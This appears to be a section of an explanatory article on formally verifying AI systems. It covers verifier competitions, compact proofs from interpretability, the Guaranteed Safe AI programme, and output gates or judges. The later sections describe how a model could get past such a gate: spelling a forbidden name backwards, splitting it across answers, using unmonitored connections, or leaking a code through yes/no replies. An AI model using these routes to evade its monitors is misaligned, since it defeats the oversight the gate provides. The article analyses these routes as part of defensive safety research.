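A large language model is at a disadvantage on both counts. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table, and a single token enters its first layer as 4,096 numbers. It is also a transformer, and transformers are very difficult to verify. The competition included two that classify images, but their proposers had cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters for that reason. Most of the image questions were about tiny changes to one picture, whereas a guarantee for every output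 of a chatbot would have to cover every prompt.

Verifiers can also have bugs. On the main set of questions, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner, α,β-CROWN, none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, and 94 from the verifier in fourth place. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote much of the code. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computer chips round their results. An input very close to the limit may then violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to supply a proof that other software can check.

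### How understanding a model shortens a proof

General-purpose verifiers use little knowledge of how a particular network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge could make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

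The researchers examined the models' weights and worked out how they do this. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The models then copy the numbers they attend to into their output, so they usually output the largest number.

This explanation allows a proof to skip most inputs. The output depends on a weighted average of what the model copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would if repeated. For example, the model must answer 40 for (5, 12, 40, 23) if it answers 40 for every input that has the same largest and last numbers and uses at most three different numbers from the original, such as (5, 5, 40, 23) and (12, 12, 40, 23). The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers, and it assumes the worst case for their order.

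Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers and make worst-case assumptions about the rest. The table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column, calculated from the proven accuracy, shows how many of the 16.8 million inputs each proof leaves without a guarantee. For the first proof, these are the inputs the model gets wrong.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Inputs without a guarantee |
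|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | 790,000 |
| Checks pairs, with a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| Checks pairs, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% | 10.9 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. This is an impressive saving for a claim about average performance, but the proof would be less reassuring as support for a safety claim, since an attacker could look for failures among the 790,000 inputs it doesn't cover.

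The correction in the third proof shows how knowledge of a model's structure tightens a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, f and g, that both depend on a number y. When y is 1, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. When y is 2, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. The lowest possible total is 9. A proof that minimizes f and g separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines f from the first case with g from the second. If the proof first moves the average of g for each y (10 or 0) into f, the first part is always 10 and the second is at least −1, which gives the correct minimum of 9.

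Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. But every explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to cover the worst way these could combine. When they simplified each of four connected tables of weights separately, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof became useless. Interval bounds fail in deep networks for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small in practice, so the difficulty may persist however well researchers understand a model. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case ones. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, has since pursued estimates of this kind,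 though these are not proofs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method mainly as a way to judge explanations. A researcher converts an explanation into a program that calculates a bound on the model's performance, and a better explanation gives a tighter bound with less computation. For larger models, judging explanations may be the method's more practical use.

### Writing down what to prove

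Even if proofs were easy to produce, they would cover only what someone had managed to specify. Finding the largest of four numbers can be specified completely in one line, but the properties proved for the collision-avoidance networks leave out a lot. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice the networks give, and left for later work whether aircraft that follow it avoid colliding, which also depends on how aircraft move.

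Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a research programme that takes this into account. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced from three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to what it does;
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen in that world;
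- a verifier, which provides the assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second. The specification requires the robot not to be moving when it touches a person, and in the world model people move at no more than 2 metres per second. The gap between robot and person then closes at no more than 3 metres per second, or 1.5 metres in half a second. A robot that always brakes when someone comes within 1.5 metres therefore meets the specification.

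If someone on roller skates approaches at 5 metres per second, the robot may hit them even though the proof contains no mistake. Developers could allow for speeds of up to 10 metres per second, but the robot would then have to brake whenever anyone came within 5.5 metres and would hardly move in a busy warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of overestimating danger.

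Melo and colleagues, who are outside the group, also support the idea. Two of the group's members, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI, and Melo and colleagues see their argument as support for that position.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI system can't be certified permanently, because no verifier can be infallible, give an answer for every system and finish in a reasonable time all at once. But the programme doesn't need all three. Its verifier may reject systems it can't assess, and its guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The definition also doesn't require a complete world model, only one detailed enough for the specification and the setting.

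These replies answer the computability objection better than the objection about specifications that a commenter raised with Christiano. The distance between a robot and a person is easy to define and measure, but whether a chatbot's answer leads to violence depends on what the reader knows, wants and does next, so the world model would have to describe people. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several world models, each with a probability, but the guarantee still fails if none of them includes what happens. The programme therefore looks much more promising for machines with a narrow task than for a general assistant.

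People also have to agree on what the specification should contain. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which people and AI systems exchange information until they roughly agree about a set of objectives. He proves lower bounds on how much they have to communicate, and these rise with the number of objectives and participants, however capable the participants are. The bounds are a much greater obstacle to specifying everything that everyone values than to specifying a short list of outcomes that nearly everyone wants to prevent.

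### Verifying an easier property

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by proving something simpler than "the output is harmless". For instance, they might prove that an answer never contains an email address from a list, as in the tests of BEAVER, or that a robot never exceeds a certain speed. An exact rule makes the oracle easy to run and its verdicts indisputable, but the proof doesn't cover harm that falls outside the rule, such as an answer that describes where to find the email address.

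The choice of property matters because people may assume a certificate covers more than it does. A company could truthfully advertise a chatbot as "formally verified" when the proof covers only a list of forbidden words.

### Training models to be verifiable

Another option is to change the network to make proofs about it easier, as Casadio and colleagues did with adversarial training. Researchers who work on images go further and train networks to have tight worst-case bounds.

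This lowers accuracy. The competition organisers trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In one case, the label was meant to stay the same even if every colour value in a picture changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. The more accurate of the two networks labelled only 57.7% of the unaltered pictures correctly, whereas ordinary networks reach well over 90%. α,β-CROWN could prove for 34.6% of the pictures that the network would still give the correct label after any such change.

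Allowing changes of only 2 steps raised accuracy to 85.4% and the share of labels certified to 60.3% for the larger of two networks. The smaller network was slightly less accurate, at 83.5%, but the verifier certified 66.0% of its labels. One reason for the higher share is that the verifier, which had 1,000 seconds per picture, ran out of time on 7% of the pictures for the smaller network and 14% for the larger one. A developer who wants certificates may therefore do better with a smaller and less capable model.

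The loss in performance could be much more serious for a language model. If a chatbot is safe only because it has become bad at its job, users will switch to a better one that its safety certificate doesn't cover.

### Restricting what a system may output

If a system can output only a few things, people can examine all of them. A company might write 500 replies for customers and let a model choose among them. Its staff could read every reply in a day, and the software could block anything else. Customers would then receive only replies that staff had read, however powerful the model was and whatever prompts it received.

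The system would lose most of what makes a language model useful, and it could still do harm by giving a reply in the wrong context. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another. Several short answers can also reveal more together than any one of them does alone. A system that can say only "yes" or "no" can reveal any six-digit code in 20 answers, because 20 yes-or-no answers distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, slightly more than a million. To prevent this, developers would have to limit how many questions a user can ask, or judge whole conversations instead of single replies.

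### Verifying a gate in front of the system

Developers who want to keep the model's full range of outputs can put a gate between the model and the user. Melo and colleagues describe the simplest version. A judge examines each input i and output o:

released output = o if the judge approves (i, o), and a fixed safe reply otherwise

If the judge approves the fixed reply for every input, it approves every output that leaves the system. The proof takes one line and requires no knowledge of the model's weights, size or activations. The model and the judge must both finish running, which is one reason Melo and colleagues require systems that halt.

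Such a gate can guarantee that no answer contains the word "Elm", the street name in the earlier example. But the model might still reveal the name by spelling it backwards or splitting its letters between two answers. The gate also has to control every way out of the system, because the guarantee doesn't cover data that an agent sends over a connection the judge doesn't see. Checking each answer also slows the system down, and the judge rejects some harmless answers by mistake.

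A judge that recognises harm by its meaning has to be a trained model, like Anthropic's classifiers. Verifying the gate therefore still means verifying a neural network, but one that can be much smaller than the network it guards and that makes only a yes-or-no decision. Examples include the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition, which perform the two tasks that Casadio and colleagues studied. Their proposers suggest using such verified networks to screen the inputs of larger systems.

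The best verifiers settled all 1,080 questions about these classifiers, but they produced a proof in only 418 cases. In the other 662, they found a point in the region that the classifier would get wrong, although that point might not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns each sentence into numbers, so a verified gate of this kind could still fail if that model represented a dangerous sentence as a harmless one.

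The guarantee that the judge has approved every output holds no matter how capable the model behind the gate is. But a more capable model may be better at finding harmful outputs that the judge approves, so developers would have to keep improving the judge as the model improves.
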